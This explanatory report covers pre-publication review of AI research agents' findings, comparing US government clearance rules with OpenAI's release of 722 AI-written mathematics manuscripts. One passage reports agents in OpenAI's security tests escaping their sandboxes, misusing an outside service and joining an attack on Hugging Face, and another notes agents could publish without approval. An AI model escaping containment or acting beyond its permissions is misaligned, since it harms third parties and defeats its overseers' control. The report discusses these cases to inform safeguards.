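# Pre-publication review of findings produced by AI research agents

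## What is pre-publication review, and what changes when an AI agent did the research?

Pre-publication review is an organisation's checks on its own research before it shares the results outside. Many companies and government laboratories have long reviewed their employees' papers. Some must now also review research that no employee carried out. AI systems can pick a problem, run the experiments or find the proof, and write the paper, all faster than people can read the results. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts from a single internal model, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

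An AI research agent is an AI system that carries out several steps of a research project, such as choosing a method, running experiments and writing up, with little human direction. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) also counts systems that handle a single stage. It distinguishes agents by who selects the next action, so a model that only answers while a scientist directs every step is not an agent.

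A finding is anything an agent's research produces that someone could release: a claim, a proof, a paper, code, a dataset or a trained model. External release means making a finding available to anyone outside the organisation, whether in a journal article or a private message to a colleague at another university. The releasing authority is the named person or body whose approval the organisation requires before external release.

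### From an agent's log to a public page

A finding made public in September 2026 illustrates the whole process. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), who work on optimisation at Purdue University, report that they set groups of commercially available coding agents to work in several fields and supplied no scientific ideas. In optimisation, some of the agents built a program that computes lower bounds. When the aim is to minimise cost, no solution can cost less than the lower bound. The program attached a certificate to each bound, a file of evidence that a separate program can check. A person could have stopped this finding at five points.

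1. Before the run, the two researchers chose the field, wrote the prompt, and gave the agents papers, software and full access to the machine. A person can refuse a topic here, or withhold network access and passwords, while there is still nothing to leak.
2. During the run, the agents kept notes and first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 benchmark problems. Anyone reading the log could have halted the work. But one run produced more notes within its first day than the researchers could read in a week, and they corrected no scientific content.
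3. At the internal check, the prompt required a fresh agent, with no memory of the work, to review every result. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired it, withdrew the claim and kept the old records. A recheck left 188 bounds standing, and a new round of computation certified 203. The audit showed no bound to be false; the fault lay in the justifications. Nobody had looked at the work by then, though a person could have insisted on seeing the audit before anything went further.
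4. At the choice of what to write up, the researchers decided which results would become papers. They went by the agents' own lists and recommendations, and by how much of their subscription allowance remained.
5. At release, they put the drafts in a public repository exactly as the agents had written them, together with the notes and checks, and stated that they had not checked everything. They were their own releasing authority, and nobody after them could have kept the finding in.

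Other projects involve people at different stages of this process. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported a proof about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, a central object in number theory. An employee with no mathematical training had asked a model to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, and the model had generated more than 600 ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents. According to the published account summarised by Gusev and Bernal Neira, mathematicians then read and condensed the argument, reviewers targeted specific gaps, and a computer checked the proof step by step.

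At the other extreme, *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes runs in which a person approved the instructions at the start and received a notice at the end. The person would also have ruled on any requests for permission, but the agents made none. One agent did the research, and another started the reviewer and passed on its comments.

Letting researchers review the work is a weaker check than requiring approval before it continues, because only required approval guarantees that somebody makes a decision. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that goes from hypothesis to formatted manuscript in about 17 hours, at an average cost of roughly $114 per project, excluding payments to participants. Researchers may review and refine its output at any stage, but they don't have to. *Paper Pilot* (2026), a proposed system for writing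 manuscripts, requires approval at eight gates, from scope to final release. It also lists conditions that halt progress, including unsupported numbers and plots that nobody can trace to data.

### What the review is for

The most obvious purpose of review is to catch errors. In mathematics, formal verification can automate part of this. A person or an agent writes the proof in a language such as Lean, and a computer checks every step. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) explain in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that passing this check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but the formal statement may differ from what the author wrote. In one documented failure, the translation turned "odd" into "prime", and the file still compiled.

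A correct finding can also be a cause for concern. A dual-use finding is one that people can use for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. For example, a method for finding software flaws can help maintainers repair them and intruders exploit them. An information hazard is a risk of harm from the spread of true information. More careful science does not reduce this risk and may increase it, since accurate instructions work better than faulty ones. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, warn that agents with access to chemistry, biology or cyber tools can lower the barriers to harmful capabilities.

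Reviewers need to check separately for private and secret data, because material with no scientific errors can still contain them. Wehr and colleagues built a system that ran online psychology studies with 288 participants, and they made the data and code openly available. Before a release like that, someone has to check whether a reader could recognise a participant. An agent's transcript may also include a password the agent used. The release checklist in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to Anthropic's coding agent, has a person confirm that no credential or private data appears in any output or transcript excerpt.

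The last purpose of review is to check that others are credited. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presented ten results from a model that the company had not released. According to the company's account, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. Experts who read the nearly 250 pages over the following days told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. OpenAI's announcement had said that the main results had seen no progress for at least a decade. A Lean certificate could not have exposed the problem, because citations don't affect whether a proof is valid.

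### Peer review, moderation and the release of a model

In peer review, outside experts assess a submitted paper for a journal or conference. It begins after the manuscript has left the organisation, and the referees seldom see the log behind it. They also rely on someone having already checked the work. *AI policies for authors, reviewers, and editors* (Jackson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of two medical journals, *JCI* and *JCI Insight*. Authors must disclose their use of AI and answer for the accuracy of what it produced, while reviewers must treat manuscripts as confidential and may not use AI tools on them. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that this division of labour fails when one researcher can produce more than they can read, because the referees' review does not replace the author's missing first check.

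Moderation by a preprint server is lighter still. Moderators at a server such as arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, consider whether a submission is scholarly and on a suitable subject. They do not referee it, and they cannot tell whether it contains an employer's trade secrets. Servers do act on some visible faults. Jimenez and colleagues note that arXiv has publicised sanctions in response to invented citations.

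Releasing an AI model is a different decision from releasing a finding. When OpenAI published its manuscripts in October, it kept the model that produced them internal, and OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the model's release as something the company was still working towards. A releasing authority considering a finding reviews a fixed text or file, while whoever releases a model has to consider what outsiders might do with it later. The two decisions are the same when the finding is itself a trained model. They also affect each other, because withholding a result achieves less once outsiders can use a model that can reproduce it.

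### Why a release is hard to take back

Anyone can copy a public file within minutes, and its owner cannot recall the copies. This may be tolerable for an ordinary mistake, since a corrected version can follow. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) recommends repositories that give each result a persistent identifier and record later changes. AGMAI is an independent group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton that advises OpenAI on how to review and communicate AI results. A record of changes is little help with an information hazard or a leaked medical record, because the first version does the damage.

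Other researchers also start to build on a result before anyone has confirmed it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira found two follow-up papers that accepted the construction as stated without checking the proof, while independent review was still incomplete. Errors in human work can also last a long time. The generalised quantum Stein's lemma, a result in quantum information theory, appeared in 2010 and came into wide use, but nobody found the gap in its proof for thirteen years.

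A released error can also spread through training data. Jimenez and colleagues describe how false outputs can enter the literature, where people reuse them and developers train the next models on them. Retracting a flawed paper would not remove what a model had already learned from it.

### What differs when an agent did the work

Volume is the easiest difference to measure. The Purdue agents, running on subscriptions that cost $800 a month, produced material for 45 potential papers and eight proposed experimental programmes within a few weeks. The drafts and documents totalled 1,699 pages. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that reviewing the 53 items at three working days each would take about 160 working days, or more than seven months of one person's time. They call this figure rough and more likely too low than too high. A review procedure designed for a laboratory that submits a few papers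 a month would leave most of this material waiting.

There may also be no author who understands the work. AGMAI describes the norm in mathematics that authors should understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. When a paper took months to write, a person could hardly produce it without understanding it, so a signature was evidence of understanding. Gusev and Bernal Neira observe that people can now sign far more than they have read, and that a reviewer can't tell from the signature whether they have read the work.

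Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argues that the agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. He makes the scientists who use the agents responsible for oversight, disclosure and answering questions. Those scientists may still be unable to answer a reviewer's questions about what the agent did. The reviewer can ask the model to explain a doubtful step, but must then check the explanation too. Eigner and colleagues keep the builders' reasoning out of their audit so that nobody reuses it as evidence.

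Fluent text makes gaps harder to see. Ding and colleagues list what a finished manuscript may conceal:

- a comparison against a weak baseline
- a run that nobody can reproduce
- an invented citation
- a result picked afterwards from many attempts.

A reviewer can't detect any of these from polished prose, so they need the provenance record, the stored account of which model, prompts, data, tools and people produced the finding. This record is often incomplete. Of the 24 systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% came with public code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution traces needed to repeat a run. The sample is small and mostly covers computational research, so the percentages may not apply to laboratory work.

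Findings from one model may also share the same fault. Seven hundred papers by people would normally come from hundreds of authors with different training and blind spots. OpenAI gave about 4,000 problems to one model, and The Indian Express, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the published results came from a single agent answering a single prompt. If that model tends to misread a certain kind of definition, the mistake could recur throughout the batch.

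Having more models review the work helps less than adding the same number of independent reviewers would. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a measurement in which a panel of nine model judges was worth about two independent votes, and Eigner and colleagues point out that two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree with each other. Shared errors do help in one way, because a reviewer who finds a fault in one paper knows what to look for in the others.

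Finally, the agent may be able to publish without asking anyone. An agent that can run commands, reach the internet and use a stored login can send files to a public repository without any releasing authority knowing. In July 2026, during OpenAI's internal security tests, agents escaped from their isolated environments onto the internet and turned an outside service into an unauthorised message board. Without being directed to, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

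The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* includes a sample instruction telling the agent not to publish, push files or use external accounts, and its checklist requires separate approval for publication. Jimenez and colleagues consider loose instructions in ordinary language an inadequate safety layer for agents that can trigger physical experiments. The same doubt applies to agents that can publish. Gusev and Bernal Neira, who admit they gave security too little thought, recommend a dedicated machine or container and only the credentials the work needs. An agent without the login for the public repository cannot post there by mistake, whatever its instructions.

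## What do institutions already check before their staff may publish?

US government bodies have written rules on what their staff may publish, who reviews it and what the reviewers look for. The Department of Defense, which now issues its rules under the name Department of War, checks official work for secrets and for conflicts with government policy. The intelligence agencies check what current and former staff write in their own time. The US Geological Survey (USGS), a federal science agency, also checks the science. An organisation that uses AI research agents could borrow from all three, but some of the rules work only if a person wrote the text.

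### Official work at the Department of Defense

Two Department of Defense instructions cover information that belongs to the department. *Clearance of DoD Information for Public Release* (2019, Instruction 5230.09) sets the policy. It requires a review before the public release of official information that concerns military matters, national security or anything else of significant concern to the department. *Security and Policy Review of DoD Information for Public Release* (2014, Instruction 5230.29) gives the procedure, which the department amended in 2017 and 2022. The Department of War still listed both instructions as current in September 2026. The review steps below come from the 2017 text.

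1. The author's own office reads the text first. It makes sure that the text reflects the organisation's policy position, contains no protected information, and would not reveal a secret to someone who combined it with public data.
2. A government employee with authority to speak for that office signs the request form. A contractor may not sign it.
3. The office sends the full and final text to the Defense Office of Prepublication and Security Review, the department's central clearance office. The clearance office can return drafts, notes and outlines without acting on them. An abstract needs its own clearance, which does not extend to the paper.
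4. The clearance office reviews the text and consults other parts of the department, or other agencies, where the subject concerns them.
5. The clearance office clears the text, clears it with optional recommendations, clears it on condition that the submitter makes certain changes, or refuses. If the submitter ignores a required change, the clearance is void.
6. The submitter has 60 days to appeal in writing. Officials try to settle appeals at a low level, and the Director of Administration and Management has the final word.

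The security part of the review covers classified information, which the government keeps secret because disclosure could damage national security. It also covers harmless-looking facts that reveal a secret when combined. An AI agent that reads thousands of public documents could assemble something sensitive this way without opening a secret file, and a reviewer who checked each fact separately would miss it.

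Not everything goes to the central office. A text must go there if it meets any of six conditions:

- a senior official in the Washington area wrote it, or plans to release it there, on a sensitive political or military topic
- it is, or could become, a matter of national or international interest
- it affects national security policy, foreign relations or negotiations in progress
- it could cause controversy within the department or with another agency
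- readers would take its author for an official spokesperson
- it contains technical data that may be militarily critical, and nobody has yet decided who may receive it.

The last condition is broad. The department's definition of "militarily critical" includes new weapons, computer security, space technology and weapons of mass destruction. It also covers data that US arms export rules might control, even if a contractor developed it independently. A paper on a new way to break into computer systems could therefore need central review even if nothing in it is classified.

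The heads of the department's component organisations decide on everything else, and may delegate that power to the lowest level competent to judge the content and the implications of releasing it. People close to the work handle routine cases, which frees the central office to review texts that could affect others.

The deadlines mainly bind the author, since the clearance office does not promise an answer by a certain day. A speech must reach the office at least 5 working days before the event. An article must arrive at least 10 working days before the date needed, a technical paper 15 and a book 30. The office may need longer for complex material and can return late submissions.

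A text cleared by the Department of Defense may still contain factual errors. The department's reviewers are not responsible for fixing them, although they may point out obvious ones as a recommendation. A paper describing a worthless experiment could pass if it contained no secrets. The office that produced the text remains responsible for releasing it, so clearance does not oblige anyone to publish.

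Students and teachers at military academies and universities have more freedom. According to the Department of Defense, they need no review for coursework that stays inside the institution. The department will clear a text for publication if it discloses no protected information, does not jeopardise the department's interests and describes official policy accurately, even if the author disagrees with that policy.

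### Private writing, during and after the job

People also write about their work in their own time, sometimes years after leaving the job. The Department of Defense's *Prepublication and Security Review of Privately Written Works* (2024) covers their blog posts, scholarly papers, memoirs and novels. It overrides the two older instructions where they conflict with it. The measure is temporary, and the Department of War's list of such measures, *Directive-Type Memorandums*, shows that it was amended in September 2025 and expires on 8 November 2026.

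Under the original 2024 text, current and former staff must submit a work if it contains official information and relates to national security, or if a non-disclosure agreement requires it. The department can require cuts to classified information, information protected by law or regulation, anything covered by the author's non-disclosure agreement, and anything else it can show poses an identifiable risk to national security. It can only recommend other cuts. It cannot require a cut merely because the work disagrees with policy, so this review is narrower than the one for official work.

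It is also slower. Authors must allow 15 business days for an article, 20 for a technical paper and 120 for a book. That last figure is nearly six months, and four times the notice that the 2017 text requires for an official manuscript. When other offices hold up a review, more senior people have to answer for the delay:

- beyond 120 business days, an officer at colonel level or a civilian of similar rank must explain the cause in writing
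- beyond 180, a general-level officer or senior executive must approve an extension and a plan for finishing
- beyond 240, the written justification goes to the official who oversees the whole system.

An author who hears nothing still has no permission, because the Department of Defense states that a lack of response is not clearance.

An author can ask for reconsideration within 30 days and appeal within 60 days to a director in the department's intelligence and security office. The author must identify each disputed cut and supply evidence that the government has officially released or acknowledged the information. A list of newspaper articles that mention it isn't enough. The author can go to court only after the appeal fails.

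The department will not take action against an author who took part in good faith if protected information later turns up in a text it cleared. This applies only if the author made every required and recommended cut and added nothing afterwards. The recommendations are therefore not entirely optional, because an author who ignores one loses this protection.

The intelligence agencies follow a common directive, number 711, signed by the Director of National Intelligence in July 2024. It covers anyone who has, or once had, access to classified intelligence through one of the agencies. They must submit relevant private writing for review before showing it to anyone without the same access, including peer reviewers, editors, co-authors and lawyers. The review must therefore happen before an author sends a paper to a journal or asks a colleague elsewhere for comments.

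The directive originally applied to material that a "fully-informed person" might reasonably think contained or derived from classified intelligence. Some readers objected that nobody can know what such a person would conclude, so they would have to submit everything. ODNI, the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, narrowed the test in its *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025). An author should submit a text if they believe an informed intelligence professional might reasonably consider it classified, even if they think it isn't.

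In the office's example, the government has acknowledged an intelligence activity, and a former officer wants to explain how it may have worked. The officer thinks the explanation is unclassified but can see why a professional might disagree, so the officer should submit it for review. A text that only repeats the official acknowledgement needs no review.

The author sends the text to their current or most recent agency. That agency should consult any other agencies involved within 10 business days and aim to finish the review within 30, or within 90 days for a book. If the review takes longer than 30 business days, the agency must tell the author why and send an update every four weeks. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *PrePublication Review* commits the agency to acknowledging a request within 5 business days. It also requires current employees to submit drafts on a classified network,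 since a draft could expose a secret on its way to the reviewers.

The author then receives a single written answer that separates what they may publish unchanged, what they must change and what they may not disclose. The agency should help find unclassified wording where it can. Approval does not endorse the information or confirm that it is true. If the agency denies the request, the author has 60 business days to appeal, and a different official must decide the appeal.

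### Review of the science at the US Geological Survey

The security reviews would not catch a mistake that poses no security risk, but USGS tries to. Its *Fundamental Science Practices* requires peer review of all the agency's scientific information, whether the agency or an outside body publishes it. This review is part of the agency's own process, so it does not rely entirely on journals to check quality.

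USGS's *What are the basic FSP requirements for review, approval, and release* gives the usual order of the checks:

1. peer review of the science
2. review of the data
3. review of names
4. editorial review, which is compulsory for the agency's own publication series
5. policy review
6. approval and release.

For some products, institutions skip checks that do not apply. The order is useful because the scientific reviewers reach their view before anyone considers policy, and the official who approves the release can see whether the work has passed.

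USGS's *Authority to Approve Information Products* delegates the director's power of approval to officials called releasing authorities, according to the content and type of product. Under USGS's *Levels of Delegated Bureau Approval Authority for U.S. Geological Survey Information Products*, updated in March 2025, new interpretations, journal articles and preprints all need their approval, so a scientist can't avoid it by posting a manuscript online before submitting it to a journal.

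The U.S. Geological Survey (USGS) tracks each step in a central database, and *A Brief Guide to Documenting the Review, Approval, and Release* (USGS, 2025) explains how to record the steps. If someone later finds an error, the agency can look up who reviewed the work and who approved it.

### Delay and suppression

Critics object that review can do more harm than the disclosures it prevents. An article in Just Security, an online forum on law and national security, argues that failings in the government's system often block, delay or deter publication. Authors lose some freedom of speech, and the public hears less from the people who know most about national security. Some authors give up and publish without review, which makes an accidental leak more likely. The requirement can also put people off government work. One of the article's writers declined national security jobs because the duty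 to submit later writing would have lasted for life.

The 2024 directive dealt with part of this. In Just Security's *The ODNI's New and Disappointing Prepublication Review Process*, long-standing critics of the system call the directive the first guidance to cover all the intelligence agencies and credit it with small procedural improvements. They still consider it a missed opportunity because the system restrains the speech of millions of current and former employees in advance.

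Delay is the easier problem to fix. The rules now set target times, and an agency that misses one must explain why to the author. ODNI also requires agencies to keep a searchable record of requests and report figures on them every year, so people can find out which agencies are slow. But the author is entitled to little else when an agency misses its target, and the directive creates no right that an author could enforce in court.

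Suppression is harder to prevent, because an employer can present an unwelcome result as a risky one. The Defense Department's rules for official work leave the most room for this, because they require a text to reflect the organisation's position and reviewers look for conflicts with policy. A study that found a favoured programme useless might fail on those grounds even if it contained no secrets. The department can reasonably reply that readers take an official publication as its own view, and that it should decide what it says in its own name. That is a good reason to control a press statement, but a much weaker reason to control a research result, whose value depends on the author having been free to find the opposite.

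The Department of Defense's exceptions suggest that it sees the difference. Teachers and students at its academies may criticise its policy, and private authors do not need to agree with it. The department also exempts its inspector general from the policy review. The inspector general investigates the department from within, and would be of little use if the department had to agree with any criticism first.

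The intelligence directive goes further and requires reviews to be "timely, reasoned, impartial, and free from political or policy bias". Several procedures help enforce this requirement. The agency must record a reason for every decision. Only people needed for the review may see the text, and only for that purpose. The agency may not punish an author for publishing what it approved, and the official who refused a request may not hear the appeal.

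These safeguards reduce the risk of suppression but don't remove it, because the first appeal still goes to someone inside the government. The most useful protection is a short list of permitted reasons for refusal. The rules for private defence writing show that an institution can protect its secrets without claiming a veto over the author's conclusions. A company that reviews its agents' findings could likewise let reviewers stop a release because of an error, a hazard, private data or missing credit, and tell them that embarrassment to the company is not a valid reason.

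### Which rules assume a human author

The three security reviews differ in what triggers them and in how far the reviewers' powers extend.

| | Official defence work | Private writing by current and former defence staff | Private writing by people with past or present access to intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Any of six conditions, such as national interest or unreviewed military technical data | Official information related to national security, or a non-disclosure agreement | An informed professional might reasonably think it contains or derives from classified intelligence |
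| **Reviewer** | The author's office, then the central clearance office | The author's current or last part of the department, or the central clearance office | The author's current or last agency, and others it consults |
| **Criteria** | Protected information and consistency with policy | Protected information and identifiable risks to national security | Classified information; the agency may also ask for cuts to other restricted information |
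| **Deadline** | Submit 5 to 30 working days ahead | Submit 5 to 120 business days ahead | Target of 30 business days, or 90 days for a book |
| **Appeal** | Within 60 days | Within 60 days, then the courts | Within 60 business days, to a different official |

Several of these rules no longer make sense when an AI agent wrote the text. For example, private authors in the defence system must submit their work personally, not through a lawyer, a research assistant or any other intermediary. If an agent did the research, no person counts as the author, so an organisation would have to name someone to submit the finding and answer for it.

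The rules also depend on authors knowing their sources. A former officer can usually say whether a detail came from a newspaper or a secret briefing. Authors need to know this when they decide whether to submit, and again on appeal, when they must cite the official release of each disputed fact. A researcher who receives a finished paper from an agent may not know where a detail came from. The provenance record has to show this, so a reviewer should be able to refuse a finding that arrives without that record.

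Staff sign non-disclosure agreements, receive training when they join and leave, and face penalties if they disclose secrets. Protection for authors who act in good faith gives them a reason to cooperate. An AI agent can't lose a job or a pension, so these incentives have to apply to the people who run it.

The timetables suit authors who write slowly. They don't allow for a batch as large as the one the Purdue agents produced, so reviewers would have to miss their deadlines or read less carefully. Leaving routine cases to local reviewers, as is the practice in defence, would help, although those reviewers could run out of time too.

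Appeals work because an author who has spent years on a book will fight for it. Perhaps nobody will care as much about one of several hundred results from an agent, so an organisation could suppress an unwelcome one without anyone complaining. Reviewers should therefore record their reasons for withholding a finding even when nobody asks for them.

Other rules carry over to agents with little change. The Department of Defense counts anything in its custody and control as official information, whoever or whatever produced it, so its policy already covers an agent's output on the department's computers. The requirement for a government employee's signature also works, because the signer approves the release and need not have written the text. The rule that silence does not grant permission applies too. A person who has waited weeks for an answer knows this, but a developer could easily program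 an agent to continue when a request times out, so the agent's instructions should treat a missing reply as a refusal.

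## What happened when OpenAI released 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts?

OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three the next day. Nine prominent mathematicians had advised it on how to release work that nobody yet understood. They had no power to stop a release, and OpenAI followed only some of their advice.

### A claim without proofs

On 8 September OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and immediately faced questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). More than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, then published an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They warned that the industry's rush to solve problems could undermine the purpose of mathematics,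 according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that the letter has more than 8,000 signatures.

Later in September OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company did not name the problems or say when it would publish the solutions, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Some mathematicians objected that they could not verify a claim without a proof. People working on open problems also could not tell whether OpenAI had already solved theirs.

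OpenAI approached several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They agreed with the company to create an independent group instead, and invited others to join. This group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), was announced on 21 September. Its nine members include Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* says OpenAI formed the group, but AGMAI gives the account above and says its members take no payment for the work.

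Unlike the Defense Department's clearance office, AGMAI can only publish advice, and companies decide whether to follow it.

In *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, Hairer (2026) writes that only AGMAI's nine members take part in its discussions. They have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from the usual duty of confidentiality. He admits that nine people cannot represent all mathematicians, and that companies may ignore the group and will try to present its statements in whatever way suits them. He joined because he thought mathematicians who refused to explain how to do better could hardly complain about the results. A reader, Jerome Buzzi, replied that the companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians if they had cared about academic standards.

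### What the group recommended

AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would involve, received more than 600 replies, and published its recommendations on 29 September. It reported that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported them, which means more than supported any alternative, but possibly less than half.

AGMAI began its recommendations by asking laboratories to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models, which other researchers cannot use. According to The Indian Express, the group was concerned about a two-tier system in which companies outpace everyone else and shut mathematicians out of their own subject. AGMAI expected the testing to continue, however, and based the rest of its advice on that assumption.

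If a mathematician fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it, AGMAI recommends the traditional route of posting a preprint, submitting the paper to a journal and giving talks about it. If nobody understands the result yet, AGMAI recommends that the laboratory do much more work before and after the release.

The laboratory should first search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if its model found the same ideas independently. It should also have a model rewrite each proof as an ordinary mathematical paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements. AGMAI accepts that current models may not do this as well as a mathematician, but still expects laboratories to do their best. Otherwise, readers who didn't ask for the papers have to do this work themselves.

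The finished papers should go to a scholarly repository that no AI laboratory controls. For each result, the laboratory should disclose the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It should formalise proofs as far as possible. If this would take too long, it may publish without a formal proof, provided it clearly states how much a computer has checked.

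AGMAI also calls for an explanation of how each problem came to the model. When a laboratory releases many results at once, it should explain how it chose the problems and how many others of comparable difficulty the model failed to solve. A hundred solutions would be stronger evidence of the model's ability if it had attempted 120 problems than if it had attempted 10,000.

Finally, laboratories should pay for the work of understanding what they publish, and give more support for more important and complex results. Existing non-profit institutions should decide who receives the money, because AGMAI wants mathematicians to direct this work. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* likewise values proofs for the understanding they give as well as their certainty.

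The steps for an initial release do not require a mathematician to read a proof before the laboratory publishes it. AGMAI also wanted significant results released as soon as possible. A company could therefore follow this part of the advice in full and still publish hundreds of proofs that no person had checked.

### What OpenAI published

OpenAI released the manuscripts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, one week after the recommendations. It sorted them into 372 families of related results. The roughly 4,000 problems came from an internal evaluation. International Business Times Australia reports that the manuscripts contain the results OpenAI considered significant enough to publish.

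Some of the claims are remarkable. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the zeta function never equals zero at a point whose real part is greater than 1/2. One manuscript claims to prove this for real parts greater than 7/8, which is a weaker statement but far stronger than anything mathematicians had proved before. They had previously ruled out zeros only in a region that becomes ever thinner higher up the plane.

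Another manuscript is about multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers), a task that takes up much of the world's computing. It claims that the number of steps can grow no faster than roughly the matrix's size to the power 2.25, down from the previous record of about 2.37. Doubling the size would then multiply the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a commentator who had not found a case in which the new method would be faster in practice.

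Nobody outside OpenAI can work out a reliable success rate for the model, because the company has not published the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, but a family may contain several results, and OpenAI left out results it thought less important.

It is also unclear where the problems came from. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that OpenAI had built test sets of unsolved research problems once its models could handle competition questions. But several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, and suggested that the model had generated these itself. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica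 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI probably published only an average for the computing used, although AGMAI had asked for a figure for each result. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. thezvi understands this as the average for each solution found, in which case it leaves out the computing used on failed attempts. The use of an average may explain why reports of the disclosure appear to conflict. Business Standard lists computing estimates among the published material, while Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* mentions estimates but adds that the company gave no specific times for individual problems.

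OpenAI did not name the model or publish the full prompts, but thezvi quotes one line of the prompt that told the model to resolve each problem even if it was "open". OpenAI summarised how the model had reached its answer for ten of the results.

Sources also differ on how many results were formally verified. According to Infobae, OpenAI's repository puts the share of main results with a Lean proof at about 42%. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 formalised results, which is 42% of 722. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said that OpenAI had published about half the results without full verification. The representative may have been rounding, or counting other kinds of check. On either figure, OpenAI released hundreds of manuscripts before a computer had checked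 their proofs.

The table compares AGMAI's main recommendations with what OpenAI did.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Published results from such a model and planned further tests | No |
| Release significant results as soon as possible | Released the batch a week after the recommendations | Yes |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | Included citations of uneven quality and promised better ones in future | Partly |
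| Write each proof as a readable paper | Called the manuscripts raw research data; some experts could not follow them | Partly |
| Use a repository that no laboratory controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with rules for revision and citation, while it explored alternatives | No |
| Disclose the model, prompts, reasoning, time and cost for each result | Gave an average for computing and ten summaries of reasoning, but no model name or full prompts | Mostly not |
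| Formalise proofs where possible and state what remains | Formalised about 42% of main results and warned that others might contain errors | Partly |
| Report failures and explain the choice of problems | Gave the approximate number attempted, but did not publish the failed problems | Partly |
| Fund human understanding through independent institutions | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, without dates | Not yet |

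OpenAI truthfully told the public that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice, but some readers could easily have taken this for approval. Hairer's worry about how others would present the group's work proved justified when Engadget wrote that the group had confirmed the breakthroughs. AGMAI did say that the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but International Business Times Australia reports that the group had not endorsed the findings. In its statement on the day of the release, AGMAI called the release the beginning of the process of human understanding, not its completion.

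### Three withdrawals in a day

On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error (for example, a plus where there should be a minus). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two depended on a construction from that manuscript. OpenAI attached a notice to each explaining the gap. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) covered the withdrawals on 8 October.

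OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. According to the announcement quoted by Retraction Watch, it repaired proofs, corrected statements, clarified assumptions and dependencies, and fixed one outdated citation. Infobae, citing the academic news site The Conversation, reports that some of the corrected papers had contained errors that invalidated their conclusions.

The 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the batch. This figure is not an error rate, because it counts only the manuscripts in which somebody noticed a fault within a day. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors and was not surprised that one mistake had spread to three papers. When papers in a batch depend on each other, a reviewer with little time should start with the ones the others rely on.

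Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. Fakti reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* gives both versions. If outsiders found the error, publication exposed a mistake that the company's own checks had missed. If OpenAI found it, the company was still auditing papers it had already published and could have avoided the withdrawals by finishing the audit first.

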